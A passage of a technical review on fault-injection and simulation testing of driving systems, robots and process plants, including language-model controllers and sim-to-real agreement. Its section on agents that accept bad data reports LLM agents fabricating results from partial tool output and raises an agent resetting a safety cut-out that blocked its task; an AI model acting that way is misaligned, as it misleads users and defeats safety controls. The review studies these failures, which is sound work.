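The hazardous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. The car was especially vulnerable when a pedestrian first appeared in its model of the surroundings and when it began to brake. DriveFI found no critical faults in one scenario where there was no other vehicle in the car's lane. The 561 faults are therefore better understood as many ways of disturbing the car at a few vulnerable moments than as separate weaknesses.

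### What the comparison with random injection shows

DriveFI was about 760 times faster than simulating every fault. It took 58 hours to cover three scenarios, including the simulations that confirmed its results, while simulating every fault in them would have taken 1,845 days. Jha and colleagues report a speedup of 3,690 times, but they compare the 615 days needed for one scenario with the four hours DriveFI spent on all three, and those four hours exclude the confirming simulations.

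The contrast between 561 faults and none is harder to interpret because the two kinds of fault ran on different systems. The bit flips ran only on DriveAV, since a software conflict prevented them on Apollo, and the guided faults ran only on Apollo. A flipped bit is also usually a much milder fault than a throttle forced to its maximum. It is fairer to compare the guided faults with the random single-output faults on Apollo, which also caused no hazards.

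Even that result could partly reflect the number of runs. If the 460 confirmed faults were the only dangerous ones among the 295,200, a random tester would find one about every 640 runs, or every four days of simulation, so a small campaign could easily miss them all.

The study provides good evidence that a prediction requiring little compute can direct much more demanding simulations to the right moments. It doesn't show how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed, because nobody simulated all the faults it rejected. It also doesn't estimate how often such faults occur on real roads, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

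Random choice can also work better when the tester first removes faults that make no sense for the task. In the robot study, Tian and colleagues found that randomly chosen valid faults created safety challenges about as often as their systematic method did. The systematic method's main advantage was covering more combinations of task, model and fault.

Other guided searches use feedback from earlier simulation runs to choose new fault settings. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this for faults in Apollo's cameras and laser sensors. They also tried to confirm their findings on a physical vehicle.

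### Injecting perception errors whatever their cause

A car may fail to detect another vehicle because of a dirty lens, a broken cable or a mistake by its neural network. In each case, the control software receives a list of objects without that vehicle. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes this list directly, without simulating the cause.

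In one simulation, a driverless car has to cross a one-way street with no traffic lights while five other cars have right of way. The simulation ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection module switched on. The odds of a collision were about 1 to 100 without injection and 3.09 times as high with it.

| Error | What the control software receives | Collision odds, compared with no injection |
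|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car is missing | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | Cars in part of the view are missing | 4.92 times |
| Angular drift | Cars appear 5° to 25° to one side | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A car that doesn't exist | 2.23 times |
| Delay | Positions that are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Wrong distances to the junction | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

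The strength of an error mattered as much as its type. The shorter delay had no significant effect, while the longer one tripled the odds. A 25° shift to the right multiplied the odds by about seven, but no shift to the left had a significant effect. Errors involving the third car reduced the odds to about a quarter. These figures depend on the traffic at this junction and on a simple rule-based controller, so they are not a general ranking of perception errors.

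For errors meant to last a whole run, the program decided once, at the start, whether to inject one, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, about 82% of these runs would have had no error even though injection was switched on, so the reported odds probably understate the effect of an error that did occur. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults were activated.

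This also casts doubt on another of their results. In the runs with lasting errors, the average closest distance to another car fell from 8.62 to 6.89 metres. If the 82% of runs without an error had matched the normal average, the overall average would have been at least about 7.05 metres, even if every other run had ended in a collision. The reported average is lower, so something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two groups. The collision results look more reliable in this respect, since the odds of a collision were not significantly different from normal at probabilities of 1% and 5%, and were 8.53 times as high at 50%.

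### Fault cases written by language models

Choosing and programming faults by hand takes time, and recent studies use language models for part of this work. Abboush and colleagues start from written safety requirements for a car, such as what it must do if its speed data become uncertain. A language model uses each requirement to select the sensor in which to inject a fault, or two sensors if the requirement involves two failures at once. An engineer decides when the fault starts.

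One study tested five language models on 134 requirements. GPT-4o did best at deciding whether a requirement concerned a sensor or an actuator, with an F1 score of 88%. An F1 score falls both when a model misses correct answers and when it gives wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 97.5% when choosing among five sensors. These results show that it can identify which part a requirement refers to, but not that it can find faults that engineers would overlook.

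The team then injected faults into a hardware-in-the-loop rig with a real automotive control unit. The rig changed messages on the car's internal network in real time, so the control software needed no modification. The harm from delaying the accelerator pedal signal depended on when the engineer chose to inject the fault. The delay did little harm in the first two minutes of a drive, but caused unacceptable changes in engine speed between 175 and 375 seconds.

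Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to turn a normal driving scenario and a description of a fault, including its timing and severity, into a program that the simulator can run. They used 600 corrected examples for training and 200 new ones for testing. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control software, 96% of the model's programs compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end. For a language model without this training, the figures were 68% and 81%. Overall, about 89% of the trained model's programs were usable, compared with about 55% of the untrained model's.

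In the generated tests, as in the hand-written ones, faults in the control software did the most harm and faults in perception the least, because a control error reaches the steering, throttle or brakes directly.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing one type of fault takes 10 minutes with their method and 12 hours by hand. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types would take 203 hours instead of 440, because the runs themselves take 200 hours either way. When a language model writes the tests, running them on real hardware takes nearly all the time, so choosing faults well becomes more valuable.

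### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

A campaign can inject thousands of faults that would never occur in use. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. Up to 72% of the injected software faults did not represent the bugs that remain in finished software, because the developers' routine tests consistently caught them. If a system survives such faults, that is little evidence that it would survive the bugs its developers missed.

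One remedy is to take faults from field data. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, proposed building a set of injected errors from records of failures of software in use. *PyResBugs* (2025) collects 5,007 bugs that escaped testing in major Python programs, each with its corrected version. Such records keep the injected faults realistic, but they describe existing software, and a new AI controller may fail in ways that no earlier system did.

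Hazard analysis instead starts with the harm that could happen and works back to what could cause it. Tian and colleagues collected reported hazards and failures of robots and related systems, grouped them, and linked each group to faults that a simulator can inject. Two experts independently reviewed the links. This method can include faults that have never occurred, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

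Hazard analysis and repair records work best together. For the tank, hazard analysis would start with water at 70 °C and work backwards to a heater that stays on too long. The cause could be a low temperature reading, a lost "off" command, welded switch contacts or a wrong decision by the language model. Repair records could then supply realistic durations for these faults. If they showed that a stuck thermometer usually stays stuck until someone replaces it, a 30-minute fault would be too short, and the test should continue until the controller switches the heater off or the water reaches 70 °C.

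## What have injected faults shown about language models in control?

When a robot drops a block during a fault test, the language model that planned its movements may have made a mistake, or the gripper may have slipped in a way no planner could have prevented. A success rate can't distinguish between these causes. A matched baseline can help, where the tester runs a simpler controller with the same faults, seeds and starting positions, and compares the two controllers run by run.

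The natural baseline for the water tank is a thermostat that follows the same 58/62 °C rule. The water overheats under either controller if the heater's switch contacts weld together, so that failure can't be used to judge the language model. But if a reading goes missing and only the language model reacts badly, the problem lies in the model or in the software that connects it to the tank.

### Two planners on one robot arm

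Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, used this method on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a red block and place it in a target zone. One planner was the language model Llama 3, which receives the block's position and writes a list of movements as structured text. The other was a fixed script that computes the movements directly. Each planner ran 75 episodes, and each episode was paired with another that had the same seed.

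There were four faults. Sensor lag gave the planner an old position for the block. Grip slip loosened the gripper as the arm lifted. The unreachable-target fault shifted every commanded position outwards, and plan corruption deleted or broke parts of the plan's text.

| Condition | Episodes per planner | Successes, script | Successes, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor lag | 15 | 15 | 15 |
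| Grip slip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreachable target | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Lag and slip together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

With the corrupted plans left out, both planners succeeded in 33 of 60 episodes (55%), and their results agreed in every pair. The language model didn't cause the dropped blocks, because the script dropped them in the same episodes. Without the script as a baseline, the 44% score would make the planner look unreliable.

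Joy concludes that the language model had no reasoning deficit under physical faults, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Both planners wrote the whole plan before the arm moved and never looked at the scene again, and the shared seed decided whether the block slipped. Neither planner could respond to a fault, so the test couldn't have shown which one responds better. Any controller that plans only once would suffer the matched failures, but one that checked the gripper after lifting might avoid some of them by picking the block up again.

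The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. In the unreachable-target runs, the block's starting position, the physics and the model's answers never varied. All five repeats at each strength therefore left the block at exactly the same distance from the target, and together they provide no more evidence than a single run.

The tie depends on how the test oracle defines success. Joy gives the radius of the target zone as 5 cm in one place and 18 cm in another. With the smallest shift, the script's block ended 17.9 cm from the centre and the language model's 18.4 cm. Under the larger radius, the script would have passed five episodes that the language model failed by 4 mm. The safety monitor also found a difference not reflected in the success rate, because the language model's runs left the permitted workspace at all three strengths of this fault and the script's only at the highest.

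### Requested and delivered faults

A campaign has to confirm that each fault took effect as intended. Several of Alpha's faults, for example, were different from the ones Joy requested.

| Fault | Requested at low, medium and high strength | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor lag | 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds every time |
| Grip slip | 27%, 52.5% and 86.5% of lifts | 2, 3 and 4 of 5 lifts |
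| Corrupted plan, Llama 3 | 46%, 73% and 100% of plans | Apparently every plan |
| Corrupted plan, script | The same | None |

When the planner asked for the block's position, the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so the lag could not be longer than that and all 15 lag episodes tested the same delay. The block had dropped 2.5 cm onto the table in that time, within the roughly 3.5 cm error that the gripper tolerates. The perfect scores show that the arm can cope with a small error in the height of a stationary block, but they are not evidence that it can cope with a lag of 1.5 seconds. Joy reports this limit.

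The slip probabilities Joy lists don't match Joy's formula, 0.10 + 0.85 × I, which gives 38%, 66% and 95% at strengths (I) of 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Five lifts at each strength are too few to tell which set the program used. The program makes one random draw per lift to determine whether there is a slip, since a draw at every simulation step would make a slip practically certain at any setting. At 240 steps a second, even a 27% chance per step would leave only about a 0.2% chance of no slip in the first twelfth of a second (0.73²⁰ ≈ 0.002).

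Plan corruption accounts for the whole 20-point gap between the planners, and the test design applied that fault to only one of them. The script passes its movements to the arm directly and never writes them as text, so there was nothing to corrupt, and its 15 successes in this row are fault-free runs. The script did better in all 15 pairs, which would happen about once in 33,000 tries if neither planner had an advantage, but a significance test doesn't check whether both planners received the fault. A fairer test would turn the script's plan into the same kind of text and corrupt both.

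The language model's score of zero is also odd. The program corrupts a plan with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × I, which is 46% at the lowest strength, so two or three of the five plans tested at that strength should have got through. Joy attributes all 15 failures to the format check, which rejected the text and left the arm with an empty plan. Since the model's plans passed that check when corruption was off, the program probably corrupted all five. The chance of that at 46% is about 2% (0.464⁵ ≈ 0.02). A programming error, such as several draws per plan, would explain it better, but Joy doesn't report how many plans the program corrupted, so the cause is unknown.

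A fault-injection study should log the delivered fault in every run and report it next to the requested one. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes such a log for a simulated chemical plant. For each actuator, the simulator records the ordinary controller's request, the command after the language model's changes, the command after the safety system's changes, and what the equipment delivers. If a fault limits a hydrogen vent to 20% of its opening and the safety system commands it to open fully, the log will show that the vent did not open fully.

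### Agents that accept bad data

A thermometer stuck at 57 °C is dangerous because its readings look normal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies a similar problem in software, where the tools are files, databases, a local web server and a command line. In each task, the fault occurs at a fixed tool call, so every model encounters it at the same point. Some faults are genuine, such as the operating system refusing access to a file. For others, a program between the agent and the tool returns the error or damaged data that a failing tool would produce.

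The researchers ran four models on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, a total of 2,100 runs with faults, and compared each final answer with the correct one. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
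| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The type of fault affected the fabrication rate more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the system denied access, 15.3% ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, with no warning to the user. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for that answer, because the agent correctly added the rows it received.

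Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the tool's reply caused the fabrication by keeping the fault at the same point and changing only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. Agents rarely questioned damaged data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once.

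Kaynar and colleagues also report that in 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The partial-data fault occurred in 307 of its 324 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. That leaves 223 runs with missing data. If all of the roughly 124 fabricated answers came from those runs, the fabrication rate when data was missing was about 56%, compared with 38.3% across all 324 runs.

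Verification helped, but it helped least with partial data, where the agents fabricated most. A second, stronger model monitored for errors, while ordinary code checked whether the numbers in the final answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because error messages trigger the monitor and a shortened table doesn't produce one. An instruction never to invent data lowered fabrication overall but not for partial data, since an agent can't report missing data it hasn't detected.

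These rates don't carry over to physical control, where the process keeps changing while the agent decides and mistakes can have physical effects. A physical process also allows a check that a shortened table doesn't, because a temperature reading that stays flat while the heater is on is suspicious.

In another of their results, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on the access-denied tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9% when the agents were free to change a file's access permissions. Changing permissions was a legitimate repair in this test, but the equivalent in a plant could be an agent resetting a safety cut-out because it blocked the task.

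### Checking a repair before carrying it out

Once someone has identified a fault, a language model can propose a way to keep the plant running. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built a system that tries each proposal in a simulator first. One agent uses a database of the plant's equipment, states and limits to choose a target operating state, and another chooses the commands. The simulator runs these commands with the fault present, and fixed rules check the result against the plant's safety limits. If the check fails, the agents receive the reason and try again. If they can't find an acceptable action in time, a safety system takes over.

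The tests used two simulated plants. In a mixing unit with four tanks, the agents switched pumps and valves on and off. In a cooled chemical reactor, they adjusted the targets of ordinary controllers for temperature, level and inflow. Each model had ten runs per fault.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weak pump | 10 | 5 |
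| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weak pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the mixing unit needed. Its mistakes with the weak pump came from switching on extra equipment, including the weak pump itself. A check in the simulator can stop a bad action, but the model still has to propose one that works. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a failed first proposal, even with the simulator's feedback. GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two corrections for the same fault, but it succeeded every time.

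The agents had an easier task than a plant operator, because the monitoring software identified the fault for them and the simulator already modelled it. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can't check a response to a fault nobody has modelled. The study also didn't compare the agents with a scripted supervisor. An ordinary search program might have done equally well in the mixing unit, where the plant's database already lists the permitted states and the equipment each one needs.

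*OperAItor* compares several ways of checking an agent's actions. The simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column, and the agents face 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. With no agent, the safety system stopped the plant in 18 scenarios. With checked actions from GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, it stopped the plant in 5 to 8. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, there were 13 stops without a check, 7 when fixed rules checked the evidence, authority and procedure for each action, and 15 when a second copy of the model judged the actions instead. A judge that shares the planner's weaknesses can apparently be worse than no judge, although the difference between 15 and 13 stops is small.

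Vyas and Mercangöz also looked for scenarios that no agent could have saved. They tried the available single actions in advance and found that none worked in four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling. These trials partly serve as a baseline, because they show that a stop in one of those four scenarios is weak evidence against the language model and that a score of 5 stops may be close to the best possible. The simulated plant paused while the agents worked, and the simulator used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, so the results don't account for delay or modelling errors.

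### Matching ordinary control without beating it

The most informative comparison with recent models uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test since the 1990s. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) put language models in charge of the plant with its more advanced control loops switched off. A model could change targets, switch those loops on, follow a prepared procedure or do nothing. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios with three seeds each. In five of them, basic control is enough and the right decision is to do nothing.

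| Controller | Emergency stops in 39 runs | Unneeded interventions in 15 runs | Correct final diagnosis | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 m³ |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 m³ |
| Scripted supervisor | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 m³ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 m³ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 m³ |
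| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 m³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 m³ |

The language models did better than basic control, but nine simple alarm rules with the same information and permitted actions also prevented every stop. So did leaving the advanced loops on from the start, which also gave the highest output. The models' clear advantage over the rules was in naming the cause of the trouble, which could help a human operator but wasn't needed to keep the plant running in these scenarios.

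The models' main weakness was intervening unnecessarily. They did so in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, although they had an exact forecast of the next six hours without intervention. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 responded to a harmless variation in the feed with five actions that together drained a vessel and caused an emergency stop. Each action had passed a six-hour simulation on its own, but the effects took longer than that to build up. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort still had no stops in 39 runs when the checks were removed, so the checks can't explain its success.

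These scenarios include changes in feed, cooling and production targets, but no broken sensors or actuators. A model that handles a change in the feed may still act on the reading from a stuck pressure gauge.

### Naming a fault in a refrigerator

Many quantum computers need a dilution refrigerator, which cools their processors to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. *Onnes* (Narisetty, Kattamanchi and Kore, 2026) simulated such a refrigerator with five types of fault. Three of them warm it in similar ways, but flow and pressure readings can tell them apart. For example, a helium leak and a blockage both reduce the flow but raise the pressure in different places.

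A panel of five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, examined 200 simulated recordings. The baseline was a random forest, a conventional classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 300 labelled examples and tested on the same recordings. The two didn't differ significantly at detecting that something was wrong, with F1 scores of 0.979 for the agents and 0.997 for the classifier. The results were different for naming the fault.

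| Method | Correct class |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no examples | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no examples | 71.5% |
| Hand-written physics rules | 91.5% |
| Random forest | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, six examples and voting | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, six examples and voting | 99.5% |

Without examples, the Claude panel misidentified all 29 helium leaks, calling 23 of them blockages. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt fixed this. In a separate test of 60 recordings, the examples alone raised the panel's accuracy from 50% to 98.3%, while majority voting over three answers didn't help on its own. One agent with both the examples and voting matched the panel's accuracy to within one recording.

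The hand-written rules are a useful second baseline because they needed no training examples either. They beat both language models until the models were given examples. But with 20% sensor noise, the rules' average F1 score across the classes fell from 0.898 to 0.101, while the random forest still scored 0.701.

Narisetty and colleagues describe 99% as an optimistic upper limit, since they chose the settings knowing which faults the agents had confused in the test recordings. The simulated faults are also so distinct that near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the agents would diagnose real refrigerators. The agents' recommended actions never affected the refrigerator, so *Onnes* tests open-loop diagnosis, not control. The agents took about 88 seconds per diagnosis, while the random forest took less than a thousandth of a second. The agents would often be fast enough for a slow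 leak, but not for a fault that needs a response within seconds.

### Where the evidence is thin

None of these studies combines a leading language model in control, broken sensors or actuators, and a matched conventional controller. The studies of process plants come closest. The road-vehicle fault campaigns in the previous section tested driving networks and conventional software, so they provide little evidence about how a general-purpose language model would handle faults while driving.

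A review, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), finds that simulation studies of language models controlling heating and cooling report promising results but don't test equipment faults or network delays. The 6,814 runs in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* include smart-home tasks, but the faults are in the model's own weights and the home's devices work perfectly.

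Drone studies have tested language models on difficult missions more than on broken parts. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) tested a real Crazyflie quadcopter on a blocked path. The drone got within a metre of its goal without a safety incident in all ten trials where it could call on a language model, and in none of the ten where it couldn't. These trials provide rare evidence from a physical machine, but every part of the drone was working.

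*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested eleven language models on two simulated autopilots, and its most revealing fault was accidental. In 13 of the failures on one autopilot, the researchers' own software accepted the model's plan and reported that the mission had started, but never flew it. The plan was correct in 11 of those cases. The study counts all 13 as failed missions, which is right for the system as a whole, but a reader who saw only the scores would blame the language models.

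## Do simulator results hold on the physical system?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in the simulator and on the physical equipment. How much it matters depends on what the simulator is used for. An engineer choosing between two controllers for the water tank only needs the better one to score higher in simulation. A company that promises warm water on 99 days in 100 needs the simulated success rate to be accurate. An engineer trying to prevent overheating needs the simulated tank to overheat in the same situations as the real one. Recent robot studies give fairly good evidence that simulators are reliable for the first use, and much weaker evidence for the other two.

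### Two measures of agreement

To measure the gap, researchers usually run several controllers in both worlds and compare the success rates. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, use two measures that have become common in robotics. Let xᵢ be the real success rate of controller i, yᵢ its simulated success rate, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all N controllers. The Pearson correlation is

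r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

It equals 1 when the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line, however steep or high that line is. It is near 0 when there is no linear relationship, and negative when controllers that do better in simulation tend to do worse in reality.

The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks only for mistakes in the order:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (|xᵢ − xⱼ| × vᵢⱼ),

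where vᵢⱼ is 1 if "i scores lower than j" is true in one world and false in the other, and 0 otherwise. For each controller, this finds the misordered partner with the largest difference in real success, then averages those differences. Zero is the best possible value.

Suppose an engineer tests three tank controllers and counts the days on which the water stays at the right temperature.

| Controller | Real tank | Simulator |
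|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 60% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, even though every simulated rate is 10 to 20 percentage points too high. The engineer would correctly choose A but greatly overestimate how often C works. If A had scored only 70% in the simulator, it would have ranked below B, which is 20 points worse in reality. The MMRV would then be (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13 and the correlation about 0.65.

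Both measures can look good by chance when there are few controllers. If simulated scores were unrelated to real ones, three controllers would still be ranked correctly one time in six, and five controllers one time in 120. With three controllers and normally distributed scores, the correlation would exceed 0.9 by chance about one time in seven.

### Five policies on the same 45 layouts

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran the same five controllers in a simulator and on a physical SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The tasks were to put objects in a bin, place one object beside another or between two others, and move an object in a given direction until it reached the next object.

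Four of the controllers were vision-language-action models that Hickok had fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to move the arm and left the grasping to one of those four, Galaxea 0.5. Each controller attempted 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on the real arm. Hickok matched the starting positions by projecting the simulated objects' outlines onto the view from the real overhead camera. The training data did not include the real room.

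| Controller | Success in simulator | Success on real arm | Difference, points | Layouts with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 | 76% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 | 64% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 | 56% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 | 64% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 | 91% |

The order is the same in simulation and on the real arm, so the MMRV is 0, and the correlation is 0.90. But the real order is uncertain. On the real arm, π0.5 succeeded 8 times and MolmoAct2 7 times, so one different result would have produced a tie. The agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5, 29 successes to 24, was not statistically significant. Hickok's 95% interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169, so some serious ordering mistakes are still possible.

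The simulated success rates were too high by 20 percentage points for the agent, 32 for GR00T (56% in simulation, 24% on the physical system) and 8 for MolmoAct2 (24% in simulation, 16% on the physical system), so no single correction would fix them all.

Hickok traces much of the gap between simulated and real results on the bin tasks to the bin's weight. The real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the simulated bin in 9 of 9 attempts, but in the real bin in only 3 of 9. Many of the larger simulated objects were also 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. These are ordinary modelling errors, and an engineer could correct the simulated bin's weight by weighing the real one.

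The comparison did not cover timing. The simulator paused and the real arm held still while the language model worked out its next step. The agent's median run on the real arm took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5 alone. The delay is acceptable when the objects stay where they are, but the result doesn't apply to a process that keeps moving.

Hickok suggests treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. The five totals in this study fit that, but other simulators have given lower success rates than the physical systems achieved.

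### Simulators that make the task too hard

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) turns a short video of a robot's workspace into a simulated copy. To check the copy, the researchers trained three policies on demonstrations from the real robot, then tested them in simulation and on the real robot, with 15 trials per policy and task. The two tasks were putting a block in a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate. The correlations between simulated and real results were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks.

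Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones, except for one policy that scored the same in both. With 15 trials, one success changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points, so the gap is only one or two trials per policy. Each near-perfect correlation is based on three data points, which are too few to infer much about how the simulator would rank a fourth policy.

SimFoundry also builds its simulated scenes from video. Ranawaka and colleagues compared five policies on each of four easier tasks without fine-tuning, and three policies on each of three harder tasks after fine-tuning them on real demonstrations. Every policy had 25 trials per task. In the table, a negative difference means the policy did worse in the simulator.

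| Task | Policies | Simulated minus real success, points | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | −66 to −36 | 0.883 | 0 |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | −44 to −32 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | −44 to 0 | 0.910 | 0.067 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | −8 to +16 | 0.960 | 0.016 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | −32 to 0 | 0.907 | 0.016 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | −8 to 0 | 0.995 | 0.008 |
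| Clear table | 5 | −4 to +20 | 0.810 | 0.016 |

The simulator greatly underestimated how well policies stacked dishes and usually overestimated how well they cleared the table. Most policies also did better at serving fruit in simulation than in reality. A team that measured the gap on one task and used it to correct results on another could easily adjust them in the wrong direction.

The MMRV is above zero for five tasks, but the simulator reversed the order of two policies in only one of them, serving fruit. Their real scores differed by 4 points, or one trial in 25. In the other four tasks, the simulator gave the same score to policies that differed in reality. In the trash task, for example, two policies failed every simulated trial, though one of them succeeded in 20% of real ones. A simulator that is too hard can't distinguish between weak controllers, because they all fail.

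One way round this is to start the simulated run partway through the task. When the marker task began with the drawer already open, simulated success rose from 4%, 20% and 0% to 52%, 76% and 36%. The real rates for the whole task were 48%, 60% and 32%. The simulated and real rates are similar partly by coincidence, because only the real robot had to open the drawer. Across the three harder tasks, starting partway through raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95, which is useful for choosing a policy.

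### Where a policy learned its task

Whether a simulator overestimates or underestimates real performance seems to depend partly on the policy's training data. Hickok's policies were trained on simulated demonstrations and did better in the simulator, while Sato and colleagues' were trained on real demonstrations and did better in reality. SimFoundry allows a more direct comparison because Ranawaka and colleagues trained one version of π0.5 on simulated data and another on real data, then tested both in simulation and in reality.

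| Task | Training data | Success in simulator | Success on real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store marker in drawer | Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| Store marker in drawer | Real | 20% | 60% |
| Throw away trash | Simulated | 48% | 20% |
| Throw away trash | Real | 4% | 48% |

In both tasks, anyone who relied on the simulator would have chosen the worse version for the real robot. This seriously qualifies the good rankings in these studies, which mostly compare policies with the same kind of training. The same could happen with the tank if one engineer adjusts a controller until it does well in the simulator and another adjusts theirs on a real tank. A comparison in the simulator would favour the first controller, even if its success depends on the simulator's errors.

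Most of the policies that served fruit and cleared the table did better in SimFoundry than in reality, even though they had no fine-tuning there, so training in the simulator can't explain all of the gap.

The fact that one simulator ranks policies accurately is also little evidence that another will. Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt the same tasks in PolaRiS, an earlier system for making simulated copies of real scenes, and compared its scores with the same real results. For the cup and bowl, the correlation was −0.40. GR00T N1.6 had the lowest real success rate, 68%, and the highest simulated one, 76%. PolaRiS ranks policies better if they first train briefly on its simulated images. The comparison skipped that step, which put PolaRiS at a disadvantage. Hickok cites a similar case in which the simulator SIMPLER had ranked policies well in its original study but agreed only weakly with new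 trials on a real robot.

### A simulator that generates video

The robot simulators described so far calculate movement from equations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) instead uses a neural network trained on videos of real robots. The network receives the robot's next movement and generates the camera images that should follow. The policy then uses those images to choose another movement, so the test is closed-loop. Nobody has to enter the weight of a bin or the friction of a table.

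To check the simulator's results, Jeon and colleagues used RoboArena, a public leaderboard for policies tested on physical robots. They ran eight of its policies in 4,186 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, starting from the opening images of RoboArena trials. The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, was 0.970. The comparison took about 100 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful graphics processor.

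Without equations, the simulator has no record of where each object is, so the test oracle has to work from the video. Jeon and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o watch each run and score the robot's progress from 0 to 5. They chose a scale because an object can vanish from a generated video before the robot delivers it, and a pass-or-fail judge would count the run as the policy's failure. GPT-4o checked the view from the robot's wrist for such errors, judged progress from two fixed cameras, and gave credit for what the robot had achieved before the video went wrong. With pass-or-fail scoring, the Spearman correlation was 0.922.

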